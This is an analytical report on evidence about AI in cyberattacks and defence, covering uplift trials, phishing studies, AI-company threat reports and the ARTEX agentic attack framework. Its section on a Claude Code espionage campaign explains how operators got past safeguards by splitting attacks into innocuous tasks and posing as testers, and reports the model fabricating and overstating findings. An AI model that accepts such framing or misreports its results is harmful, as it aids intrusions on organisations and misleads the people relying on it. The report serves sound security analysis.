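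Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a joint body of the NCSC and the science department, has tried frontier models on public-sector systems. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two pilot schemes used the models to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a series of internal hackathons found over 400 flaws that officials then patched; the 400 may be part of the 1,000. Neither total comes with a breakdown by severity or a comparison with ordinary scanning tools, which might have found many of the same flaws. The British trials stand out because the flaws got fixed. The government controlled the systems it was searching and could order the repairs itself.

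### The offence-defence balance

Security researchers use "offence-defence balance" to mean whether attackers or defenders gain more from a technology. AI that finds software flaws gives both sides the same ability, but the work that follows differs. An attacker needs one exploit that works against one victim, while the defender has to confirm the flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else, release it and get it installed on every machine that runs the software. The balance therefore depends heavily on how long it takes to fix a flaw everywhere once it is found.

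The British government has a figure for part of that time. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in October 2026 that a central monitoring service had helped to cut the time taken to fix identified weaknesses from 50 days to eight. He credited the service and not AI. Suppose, for illustration, that on each day a flaw stays open there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds and uses it. The chance that this happens before the repair is

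1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5% with a 50-day repair time, and

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7% with an eight-day repair time.

The faster repair cuts the risk by four-fifths. But if AI also makes attackers faster and the daily chance of attack rises to about 6%, the eight-day repair leaves the same 39.5% risk as the 50-day repair did originally. At 10% a day the risk is 57%, higher than it was originally, although a government still taking 50 days would almost certainly suffer an attack. Faster repair therefore reduces risk at every level of threat, but it keeps risk below the original level only if attackers become less than about six times faster.

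Finding flaws faster also increases the number waiting to be fixed, which equals the number found per day multiplied by the days each takes to fix. An organisation that finds ten a day has 500 open at the old repair time of 50 days and 80 at the new one of eight. Several of Anthropic's partners said that their rate of finding bugs had risen more than tenfold. At 100 a day, the organisation would have 800 open even with eight-day repairs. These flaws existed before anyone found them, but an attacker with a similar model can find them too.

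Repair time also covers only the machines the repairer controls. When a maintainer fixes a widely used program, attackers can learn from the fix where the weakness was, and Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview can write exploits for known flaws that users have not yet patched. Health-care organisations take 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, against 60 to 90 in other sectors, according to the health research agency that co-funded the AI Cyber Challenge.

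Anthropic's researchers expect defenders to win in the long run. They cite the precedent of fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge amounts of random input. People feared it would help attackers, and it did, but it has since become a standard tool for securing open-source code. Defenders can also run a model over their code before they release it, when no attacker has seen it. The researchers concede that attackers might gain in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly.

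The evidence so far supports the optimistic view best where the people who find a flaw also own the code. Firms using Anthropic's Claude Security tool on their own code patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, while by the same date in May open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said it was "a huge, open question" how much organisations with fewer resources would benefit. She said critical infrastructure providers in particular find it very hard to patch.

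### The burden on maintainers

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic has said that it is itself "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). In October the company launched OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects on request and leaves the checking to the maintainers, which moves much of the bottleneck to them.

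Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, gives the best account of what this involves in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). An automated email on 5 November reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg filed them over several days to soften the effect on the team, whose members then worked "fiercely" through them. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the issue backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the weakness it described. Some of the suggested patches were nearly right, but more often a person had to read an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open two weeks later.

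The curl team confirmed only 11% of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities, compared with Anthropic's 94.2%, but 41 of them (91%) identified a real defect, which is close to the rate that the outside firms found. The confirmation rates differ because the curl team asked whether a defect endangered anyone, and it had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. The scanner had also rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, and one heavily audited program can't represent all open-source software. Stenberg says that the reports were of high quality but too often called bugs vulnerabilities, and he may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

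Earlier scans had not found all of curl's flaws. In August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security were finding nothing more. Within days, a system built by the security company AISLE had found six more vulnerabilities, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), a post by AISLE, which sells the system. In October, the curl project brought a release forward by several weeks to fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them "rather significant" (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). A clean report from one scanner therefore gives a defender only limited assurance, since an attacker may be using another.

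### Trials that measure uplift

None of this shows whether AI lets a person carry out an attack that they could not manage before. The strongest evidence on that question comes from a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, a research organisation. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports that 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers were interested in attackers with less than expert skill. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ in skill or enthusiasm from those who don't.

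The trial found no statistically significant uplift. Participants generally struggled even with AI help, and they almost never completed the harder challenges. This is evidence about the chatbots of 2025, but it doesn't show that they gave no uplift. As a rough guide, if the trial split its participants evenly and 30% of those without AI succeeded at a task, it would have had a good chance of detecting a rise to 50% but would probably have missed a rise to 40%. Where almost nobody in either group succeeds, success rates also can't show whether a tool brings novices close to success or does nothing.

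RAND's own researchers no longer treat the result as a guide to current risk. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, conclude that the AI systems available by April 2026 make offensive skills much more widely available than 2025 models did, even to people without special expertise. Their follow-up compares the performance of AI agents and humans. It is good evidence about agents that need little steering, for which capability and uplift are nearly the same. It does not replace a second trial, because a novice might still choose a bad target, misread the result or give up, and only an experiment with novices would show how often that happens.

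Other studies of people are weaker, mostly because nobody assigned the participants at random:

- IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day contest run by Hack The Box, a company that provides security exercises. It compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges. Experienced teams gained considerably and less skilled ones did worse. This is the largest sample available, but the AI teams may have differed from the others in ways that had nothing to do with AI.
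- *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) examined 41 people using AI in a capture-the-flag contest. Of these, 34 were undergraduates, and only three ranked as experts, too few to support a comparison between experts and novices.
- *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one person with no hacking experience, who was also the researcher. With an AI framework she solved four of five challenges. She failed the one that contest entrants had also found hardest.
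- CSIRO (2025), Australia's national science agency, analysed ten months of data on 45 professional defenders with access to ChatGPT-4. They asked it just over 3,000 questions, or about seven per person per month, mostly for routine tasks such as interpreting data and editing text. This records how defenders used the tool and does not estimate how much better it made them.

The contest and the RAND trial fit a plausible account in which AI tools at first amplified existing skill and did little for beginners, but that account may already be out of date. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This is a developer's anecdote about its own staff, with no count of failed attempts, and software engineers are hardly typical novices. Still, participants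 in RAND's trial almost never managed to do what it describes.

### Agents against professional testers

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), a study led by researchers at Stanford University, compared ten professional testers with several AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The agents included the researchers' own scaffold, ARTEMIS. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

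ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its submissions were valid. One version cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with roughly $60 an hour for a professional. Most of the existing agents did worse than most of the humans, so the scaffold accounts for much of ARTEMIS's success. ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface.

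The researchers acknowledge several limits. They had too few participants to run meaningful statistical tests, so "second of eleven" describes one contest and does not support a general ranking. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work over four days, whereas most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The short time limit probably helped ARTEMIS, which could pursue several lines of attack at once. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and manually approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked.

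ARTEMIS shows that, in late 2025, an agent could compete with a person on a network that was not built for testing. It is sometimes cited as evidence of uplift, but it did not measure what a person could do with an agent.

### Phishing experiments

Phishing is easier to study, because researchers can send messages and count clicks. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues divided 101 participants into four groups. The share who clicked was 12% for generic emails, 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote alone, and 56% for emails produced by AI with some human editing.

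The uplift in that experiment depends on the attacker. Someone who would otherwise have sent generic emails gains 42 percentage points in click rate. An expert gains no clicks and saves only the hours spent on research and writing, but that saving may matter more, since experts' time used to limit the number of personalised messages. The parity between AI and experts is also imprecise. With about 25 people in each group, a measured click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 73%.

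A click is also an early step in an attack. The experiment did not establish how many recipients would have given up a password, or whether an employer's filters would have stopped the message first.

### What real targets add, and what the experiments miss

Real systems are untidy in ways that are hard to simulate. Zero Energy had no real users and no old, neglected machines, while a university network has plenty of both. Outsiders can also check results on real software. Stenberg could publish a verdict on all 45 curl reports, but nobody outside AISI can do the same for a run on its range.

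However, researchers who scan real software can't calculate what share of its flaws a model catches, even from 37,966 findings, because nobody knows how many flaws a project such as curl or OpenBSD contains. DARPA could calculate a 77% detection rate because it had planted the 70 flaws itself. Few of the counts address whether an attacker could get past a particular company's other protections to reach a flaw.

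Experiments with people have a different limitation because the participants are not criminals. Volunteers stop when the session ends, while a criminal can keep trying for months until the money runs out, so trials tend to understate the threat. Volunteers also don't risk arrest, which deters some people who have the skill, so trials tend to overstate it. No trial has measured either effect.

Timing is the most practical problem. RAND finished its trial in January 2026, and by April the tools had changed enough for its researchers to revise their view. Regulators most need an experiment that randomly assigns novices to work with or without a current agent, on a network whose defenders respond. To reliably detect a rise in success from 10% to 20%, it would need about 200 people in each group, or about two and a half times as many participants as RAND had. It would also have to report within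 months, before the agent became obsolete.

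## Malicious code and attack assistance reported by AI companies and malware analysts

The volunteers in those experiments were not criminals, so evidence that attackers use AI has to come from people who watch attackers. AI companies study accounts on their own services, while malware analysts study hostile code, criminal forums and victims' machines. Both publish threat reports, which describe malicious activity that a company or agency has observed. The first threat reports on chatbots appeared a few weeks after ChatGPT's release.

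### Forum posts and criminal chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By 6 January, Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023) had described three cases from criminal forums. One member had posted a program that searched a computer for 12 common file types, copied the files and sent the copies over the internet. Check Point's analysts confirmed that it worked, but it sent the files without protecting them, so other people might have obtained them too. Another member, who went by USDoD, posted what he called his first script and said that OpenAI's tool had helped him finish it. It was a jumble of encryption functions that someone could have turned into ransomware after fixing its errors. The third case was a discussion of how to build an online black market, in which the only code looked up cryptocurrency prices.

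Check Point called the tools "pretty basic". Bruce Schneier agreed in *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (2023) that the code "isn't that good, but it's a start". He thought it mattered because it gave less skilled hackers new abilities.

Unlike most later threat reports, these posts put the code on a forum where others could read it and judge its quality. They are still weak evidence of uplift. USDoD seems to have had little technical skill, but he was already selling access to compromised companies and stolen databases, and Check Point reported no victims of any of the three tools.

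In mid-2023 sellers began to offer chatbots made for criminals. The best known was WormGPT, a subscription service without ChatGPT's refusals. Its maker had reportedly built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 that was much weaker than the model behind ChatGPT. The security company SlashNext tested WormGPT that July by having it write a fraudulent email demanding payment of an invoice, and found the result alarmingly persuasive. The test did not cover WormGPT's ability to write code.

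By November 2025 there was a mature market in criminal AI tools, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), the first of five editions that trace how Google's view of AI-enabled attacks changed over a year. Like legitimate software companies, sellers offered free versions with advertising and paid versions with more features, and they advertised nearly every notable product as helping with phishing. These advertisements don't prove that the products work, and the February 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that one of them was misleading. Xanthorox, sold as an independent model, ran on commercial models whose safeguards someone had bypassed. Some criminal chatbots are therefore resold access to ordinary models, and the companies that run those models can cut off that access.

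In under three years, the reported work of people with little skill went from a script with errors to a product for sale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling ransomware that AI had generated.

### An espionage campaign run largely by Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a more serious case, involving a group that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to the Chinese state. The group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, which would be about one in six targets if a handful means about five.

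The operators built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to divide each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. The model then explored the targets' systems, found flaws, wrote exploits, collected credentials and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Most of the tools it used were freely available security-testing programs.

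Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved a few decisions, such as when to move from exploration to attack and what data to take.

The company did not define a unit of tactical work, so it is hard to know what the percentage measures. It did publish two examples comparing the model's working time with the operators'. In the first, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the second, the model worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. On those figures, people did between about 1% and 14% of the work by time. However, they made most of the consequential decisions, because the attack did not proceed to exploitation or theft until someone approved it.

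Anthropic's main evidence that the model worked without step-by-step direction is the speed of the campaign. At its peak it produced thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than anyone could type. This rules out a person chatting with the model, but ordinary automated software could still have done part of the work.

The model also often overstated what it had found and sometimes fabricated data. Some of the credentials it reported did not work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were public information. The operators had to check all its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Check Point later saw similar errors in the cryptocurrency campaign.

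Security researchers objected that Anthropic gave outsiders very little to check. Threat reports normally include indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that defenders can look for in their own records. Anthropic published none and named no victims. It said it had notified the affected organisations and the authorities, so some people could compare its account with their own evidence, but the public could not.

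The objection weakens some parts of the report more than others. A company has little to gain from falsely claiming that a foreign intelligence service misused its product, so it is reasonable to believe the campaign happened. Anthropic's 80–90% estimate and its claim that this was the first such attack deserve more caution, because they make its model look powerful and nobody outside the company can test them.

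### The study of 832 banned accounts

A single campaign may be exceptional. Anthropic's broader analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026), covers the 832 banned accounts from the year to March 2026. The researchers matched each user's requests against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

| What the account holder sought help with | Accounts | Share of 832 |
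|---|---|---|
| Developing malware | 560 | 67.3% |
| Hiding malicious code from security software | about 538 | 64.7% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a compromised network | 54 | 6.5% |

Most of these people used the model to prepare attacks, and few used it once they were inside a victim's systems. Anthropic was most worried about those few. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, and the 54 accounts whose users sought help moving through a network averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 across all accounts.

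The 6.5% figure may be low because attackers needed no help at that stage, found the model unreliable there, or never got that far. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it records requests, not the outcomes of attacks. Guru and colleagues included only the 832 banned accounts with enough detail to match against the catalogue. That probably favours heavy users, so the typical account's 16 different methods may overstate how widely an ordinary criminal uses AI.

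The study's most striking finding is that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The odds show how much better it would have to be to explain everything:

33.5 / 66.5 ≈ 0.50 in the first half

56.1 / 43.9 ≈ 1.28 in the second half

1.28 / 0.50 ≈ 2.5

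If the real mix of attackers had not changed, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching risky accounts relative to the rest. Some of that improvement is plausible, because the company expanded its detection of cyber misuse after the espionage campaign, during the second half of the study. Anthropic also bases the score partly on the output of its own automated filters, so a change in the filters could raise scores even if behaviour stayed the same.

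There are some independent signs of a real shift. Requests to list the accounts on a system, which usually mean the attacker is already inside, rose by 8.9%, while requests to develop attack tools fell by 12%. These changes are small compared with the jump in the risk score, and Guru and colleagues found that the most common methods and their frequency hardly changed over the year. The study is therefore good evidence of what people ask a model to do, but much weaker evidence of how fast the danger is growing.

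### Malware that queries a model while it runs

In the cases so far, a person used a model to write code or run an attack, but malware can also contact a model itself. Ordinary malware carries fixed instructions, which security software can learn to recognise. A newer kind sends a request to a language model from the victim's machine and carries out the instructions it receives, so the file itself need not contain the harmful instructions.

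Google described this as a first in its November 2025 edition and sorted the examples by how far they had progressed. It listed PROMPTFLUX as experimental. The program was designed to avoid detection by having Google's Gemini model rewrite its code, but its developer had switched that function off, and Google found that the program could not yet compromise a device or network. Google also listed PromptLock, a university ransomware prototype, as experimental.

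A Russian military hacking group used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program posed as an image generator while asking a model for commands to collect documents and system information, and Google Threat Intelligence Group noted that it ran those commands blindly. Of two other programs used in real operations, one searched victims' machines for secrets using AI tools already installed there, and the other only contained text intended to mislead AI-based security software.

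Google called this malware "still nascent", and the details support that judgement. The commands that PROMPTSTEAL requested were simple enough that its makers could have written them. Getting them from a model may have made the program harder to recognise, but it also made the program dependent on an outside service that could refuse the requests, fail or close the account.

That dependence gives AI companies some power over such malware, and Google disabled the accounts behind PROMPTFLUX. Google had no such control over PROMPTSTEAL, which used an open-weight Chinese model on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Billy Leonard, a technical lead in Google's threat group, told Axios that his team was watching this closely (*AI-powered malware is here*, 2025). An attacker who ran the model on a private server would not need an outside service at all.

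Two later examples were more elaborate. HONESTCUE used Gemini to generate the code for its second stage, but Google thought that one person or a small group was still testing the idea. PROMPTSPY, a program for Android phones, sent Gemini a description of the screen and performed the taps and swipes that Gemini returned. The May 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that Google had found no app containing PROMPTSPY in its official store.

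### How Google's verdict changed

In the May edition, Google also said it had "high confidence" that criminals had used AI to find and exploit a zero-day, the first such case it had seen. The flaw let someone who already had a valid password skip the second login check in a popular administration tool. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once, and Google says its early discovery may have prevented this.

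Google inferred AI's role from the attack program, which contained many explanatory notes, a textbook layout and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. These are good grounds for thinking that a model wrote the program, but they don't show who found the flaw. As evidence that a model found it, Google argued that the flaw was a contradiction in the targeted software's logic, which language models are good at noticing and conventional scanners often miss. A skilled person could notice it too, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence that a model wrote the program. The method also works only when attackers leave the model's notes in place.

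In September, Google reported that an apparently criminal operator had used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign in under six hours, stealing thousands of credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). However, Google had not seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets.

*AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) covers Google's November report, which described a system Google named exploit_agent. The system studied newly released patches to work out what they fixed, then attacked websites that had not installed them, with no person involved. Google's analysts found it on a server that its operator had left exposed, alongside data stolen from victims.

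| Edition | Main new finding | Google's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Malware that queries a model while running | "still nascent" |
| February 2026 | HONESTCUE, at the testing stage | No "breakthrough capabilities" among state groups |
| May 2026 | A zero-day exploit probably developed with AI | A move towards "industrial-scale application" |
| September 2026 | A credential-theft campaign built and run in under six hours | "a gradual maturation of tradecraft" |
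| November 2026 | exploit_agent | "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" |

Google's statement changed between September and November largely because one careless operator left a server open. If the server had been closed, Google might have repeated its September statement while the same system kept running. "We have not observed it" in a threat report is therefore weaker evidence that something isn't happening than it seems.

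The November finding also has gaps. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not give the number of victims, name the operator, or establish that an exploit from this system had led to the stolen data. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, was more measured than the headlines, saying in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers were mostly still targeting known, unfixed flaws, but with "much greater speed and scale".

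### What other companies can confirm

A threat report is more convincing when a second company has seen the same operation from a different vantage point. OpenAI and Microsoft did something like this in February 2024, when they jointly reported on five state-linked groups that had used OpenAI's models, mostly for research, translation and help with code. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 offered attackers little beyond what existing tools could do. In October 2025 it still reported that attackers were mainly using AI to speed up old methods.

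Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. The attackers compromised companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi and used them to reach particular guests. Microsoft had published its own account of the same method in July, calling it CaptiveCrunch.

Microsoft sees much of what happens on its customers' computers and accounts, and its work confirms that someone was stealing data in this way. The evidence of what the AI did comes from Anthropic. In its account, the attackers' agents checked whether security products had detected their malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. Anthropic concluded that capable attackers could "at least in theory" get round new detections faster than defenders could produce them. That is a prediction, and Anthropic gives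 no figures for how often this rebuilding succeeded.

Anthropic also published indicators of compromise this time, which answers part of the criticism of its 2025 report. Other defenders can now search their records for the same addresses, but they still can't see the conversations with the model. They can therefore confirm an intrusion more easily than they can confirm AI's share of the work.

### How common AI-enabled attacks are

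One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of misuse exists and what form it takes. The 2025 and 2026 reports show that attackers use AI for more than polishing emails. Judging how common a use is, however, requires knowing the total from which the reported cases come.

Threat reports don't give the total number of malicious users. Anthropic's 832 accounts would be 83% of them if there were 1,000 and less than 1% if there were 100,000, and the company can't tell which is nearer the truth. An account also doesn't always correspond to one attacker. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared under the names of innocent users. In *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's Hultquist told ITPro that every attacker now probably uses AI "in some capacity". He may well be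 right, but this is an assumption rather than a count of attackers who use AI.

Companies also do not publish a random sample of cases. Anthropic states that those in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. Readers will therefore overestimate how sophisticated AI-enabled crime is if they treat published cases as typical, and underestimate how much there is if they treat them as complete.

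Each AI company mostly sees activity on its own service. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how Claude is used. Google's September edition describes a China-linked group that switched between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex to write exploits and phishing messages. Each of the three companies could have seen only part of that work, which might have looked minor on its own. Google has a wider view than most because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins for clients, whichever model the attacker used.

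Open-weight models are the largest gap in this evidence because no provider has a record when attackers run a model on their own computers. Google's analysts identified PROMPTSTEAL in attacks on Ukraine, and they found exploit_agent, which used both locally hosted and commercial models, only because of the exposed server. If stricter safeguards push attackers towards open models, AI companies will report fewer cases even if the number of attacks does not fall. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and credits its safeguards, but it can report only the misuse it detected.

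Commercial interests affect these reports in more than one direction. AI companies benefit if their models seem powerful, and security companies benefit if attackers seem powerful. Anthropic ended its espionage report by arguing that the abilities the attackers exploited also make Claude crucial to defenders. Hultquist concluded that defenders will have to use AI agents too, and Google sells them. But companies also have a reason not to disclose embarrassing cases, because admitting that criminals use a product can bring lawsuits and regulation. The published cases mostly end with the company closing the accounts, the outcome that reflects best on it.

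### Whether the attacks would have failed without AI

The harder problem is estimating what an attacker would have done without AI. Anthropic's September 2026 report defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and assesses speed, scale and depth. That is close to the right definition, but Anthropic observes only the attack with AI and relies on experienced investigators to judge what would have happened otherwise.

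The cases do not always seem to support those judgements. Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". One of its examples is a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly 50 organisations and used AI agents to search for flaws around the clock, finding more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Two of its members were undergraduates, inexperienced by the standards of a spy agency but not novices. They were studying at a school of computing, and one had been an intern at a security company and was being considered for an offensive hacking job at another.

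The criminals around ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, are a similar case. In one theft they took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and Anthropic says that AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic also acknowledges that the criminal trade the group's affiliates joined existed before AI. AI may have let them rob more victims in the same time without enabling any single theft that was impossible before.

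That difference matters less for expected losses than it first appears, because more attempts raise losses even if a skilled person could have carried out each attack by hand. Threat reports are better evidence that AI increases the number of attempts than that it raises the success rate, because logs record how fast an operation ran and how many organisations it reached.

Companies could make the evidence much stronger without naming victims. They could publish how many accounts they examined as well as how many they banned, and state when they changed their detection methods. For groups that investigators have followed for years, they could compare the number of victims and the time from first access to theft before and after the group adopted AI. This comparison could not isolate the effect of AI, since the group may have changed in other ways, but it would use records of the group's earlier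 attacks instead of guesses about them.

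## Attacks on organisations attributed to AI

A company that runs an AI model can read an attacker's requests to the model, but the organisation under attack normally has only its own records, which show what the attacker touched and how quickly. Since September 2026, several governments have concluded from such records that AI played a part in attacks on them. Over the same period, criminals and spies increasingly adopted agentic offensive frameworks, above all ARTEX.

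### How ARTEX spread

Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that Microsoft dates the first misuse of ARTEX to August 2026, within weeks of its publication on 26 July. The campaign that made it notorious began in late September, when an attacker used ARTEX with Anthropic's Claude against South Korean financial companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike judged the attacker, with moderate confidence, to be a Chinese speaker looking for money. The FBI says that attacks on South Korean financial companies exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

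CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October. ARTEX's developer denied any part in the attacks and withdrew the code the next day, but other users had already made more than 12,000 copies. The withdrawal evidently did little to limit the tool's use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) reports that by 24 November Infrawatch, a security company, had found more than 130 variants and had seen the number of ARTEX servers rise sharply early that month.

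State groups adopted ARTEX too. In October a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and links to the Chinese state used it against ConnectWise, which sells software for managing IT systems. By late November Microsoft had seen four Chinese and two North Korean groups using it, including Salt Typhoon, which is known for spying on American telecoms companies. One attack went from choosing targets to privileged access in under three hours, and in another an agent stole data five minutes after starting its search. Google's analysts still call the current use of such frameworks unsophisticated but effective.

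Decoy systems that Amazon runs to attract attackers recorded ARTEX agents at work between 3 October and 5 November. In the most prominent campaign, the attackers stole keys to paid AI services and used them to run the agents that searched for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). Attackers whose victims pay the running costs have little reason to limit the number of attempts.

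The scale of the damage is harder to establish, and some widely repeated figures conflict. The FBI says the ConnectWise attack gave access to more than 2,250 customer accounts, but Help Net Security describes attempted sign-ins to that many accounts. CrowdStrike reported more than 200 targets and nine confirmed compromises in a Chinese espionage case, while The Vanguard USA reported about 140 breaches in the same case. The agents may have got some kind of access to 140 organisations, with CrowdStrike seeing what they did next in nine. If so, the success rate is about 70% or 4.5%, depending on what counts as success.

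Counts of ARTEX installations have similar problems. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 exposed consoles in early November, but about 650 sat in two blocks of identically configured machines, leaving roughly 815 that look distinct. Some belong to authorised testers, as a Censys researcher acknowledges in UA.News' *Over 800 exposed Artex systems found online*, and the scans miss many others because their operators keep them on private networks. The totals show that the tool spread fast, but not how many people are attacking with it.

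### What the NCSC found

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post published on 24 November by three NCSC staff, describes what the agency had learned from incidents in several sectors. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes their finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". They added that the frameworks attackers used gave the typical attacker no new capability, but that speed, persistence and cost had changed. An agent searches exhaustively, learns from each failure immediately and runs cheaply on open-weight models or on access bought from illegal resellers.

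The same post credits the frameworks with "an uplift in capability", which is consistent with the earlier statement if the comparison is with a typical attacker who lacks the tools. Such an attacker could already have carried out each step, but not against so many organisations for so little money. The frameworks mostly increase the number of attempts, but they can also raise the success rate, because agents can find within minutes a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

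The FBI's 13 November warning about attackers with minimal expertise goes further than the NCSC's claim. The agencies may be describing different people, since someone who could not use the ordinary tools has much more to gain than the NCSC's typical attacker. Neither agency has published the cases behind its judgement, and no published trial has tested ARTEX with novices. The NCSC's claim is easier to accept because it matches Microsoft's analysis of ARTEX.

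The NCSC found that standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen, and that the frameworks are noisy, generating heavy traffic that monitoring can detect. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports the FBI's concern that a fast attack may be over before anyone responds to the alarm. Noisy attacks are currently the easiest for investigators to detect, so if developers build stealthier frameworks, as the NCSC thinks they may, the number of AI-enabled attacks detected could fall while the real number rises.

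### The European Commission

The European Commission has given the firmest official account of AI use in an attack on a government body. It detected an incident on 22 October, confirmed it four days later and took several applications offline, but said nothing in public until 19 November, the day Politico broke the story. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, then told reporters that its investigation had confirmed "an AI generated cyber campaign" using a publicly available tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). Associated Press' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) reports that on 23 November the Commission warned users of EU Academy, a training website for outsiders, that the attackers had taken data including names and email addresses.

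The Commission has confirmed the attack, the data leak and the use of AI, but it has not named the AI tool or published its evidence that one was used. Politico reported that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had detected ARTEX. In public, CERT-EU said only that ARTEX was "highly likely" to be behind similar activity against the bodies it protects, and it did not mention the Commission.

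The claim that China was responsible has much less support. Four EU officials told Euronews anonymously that a China-backed group carried out the attack, citing its sophistication and the use of ARTEX, according to UNN's *IT system outage paralyzed the European Commission amid a cyberattack*. Anyone can download ARTEX, and criminals and North Korean groups use it, so its presence barely narrows the list of suspects. The argument from sophistication also fits poorly with Google's view that attackers use these frameworks in unsophisticated ways. The officials may have better evidence that they could not share, but the Commission has not blamed anyone.

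It has also not said how many people lost data, which weakness let the attackers in, what they wanted, or whether the attack is over. When network problems stopped thousands of Commission staff from working on the morning of 3 December, some suspected the attackers. 24 Chasa's *Хиляди служители на ЕК не могат да работят* reports that the Commission blamed overnight maintenance, and that several applications disabled after the October attack were still only partly restored.

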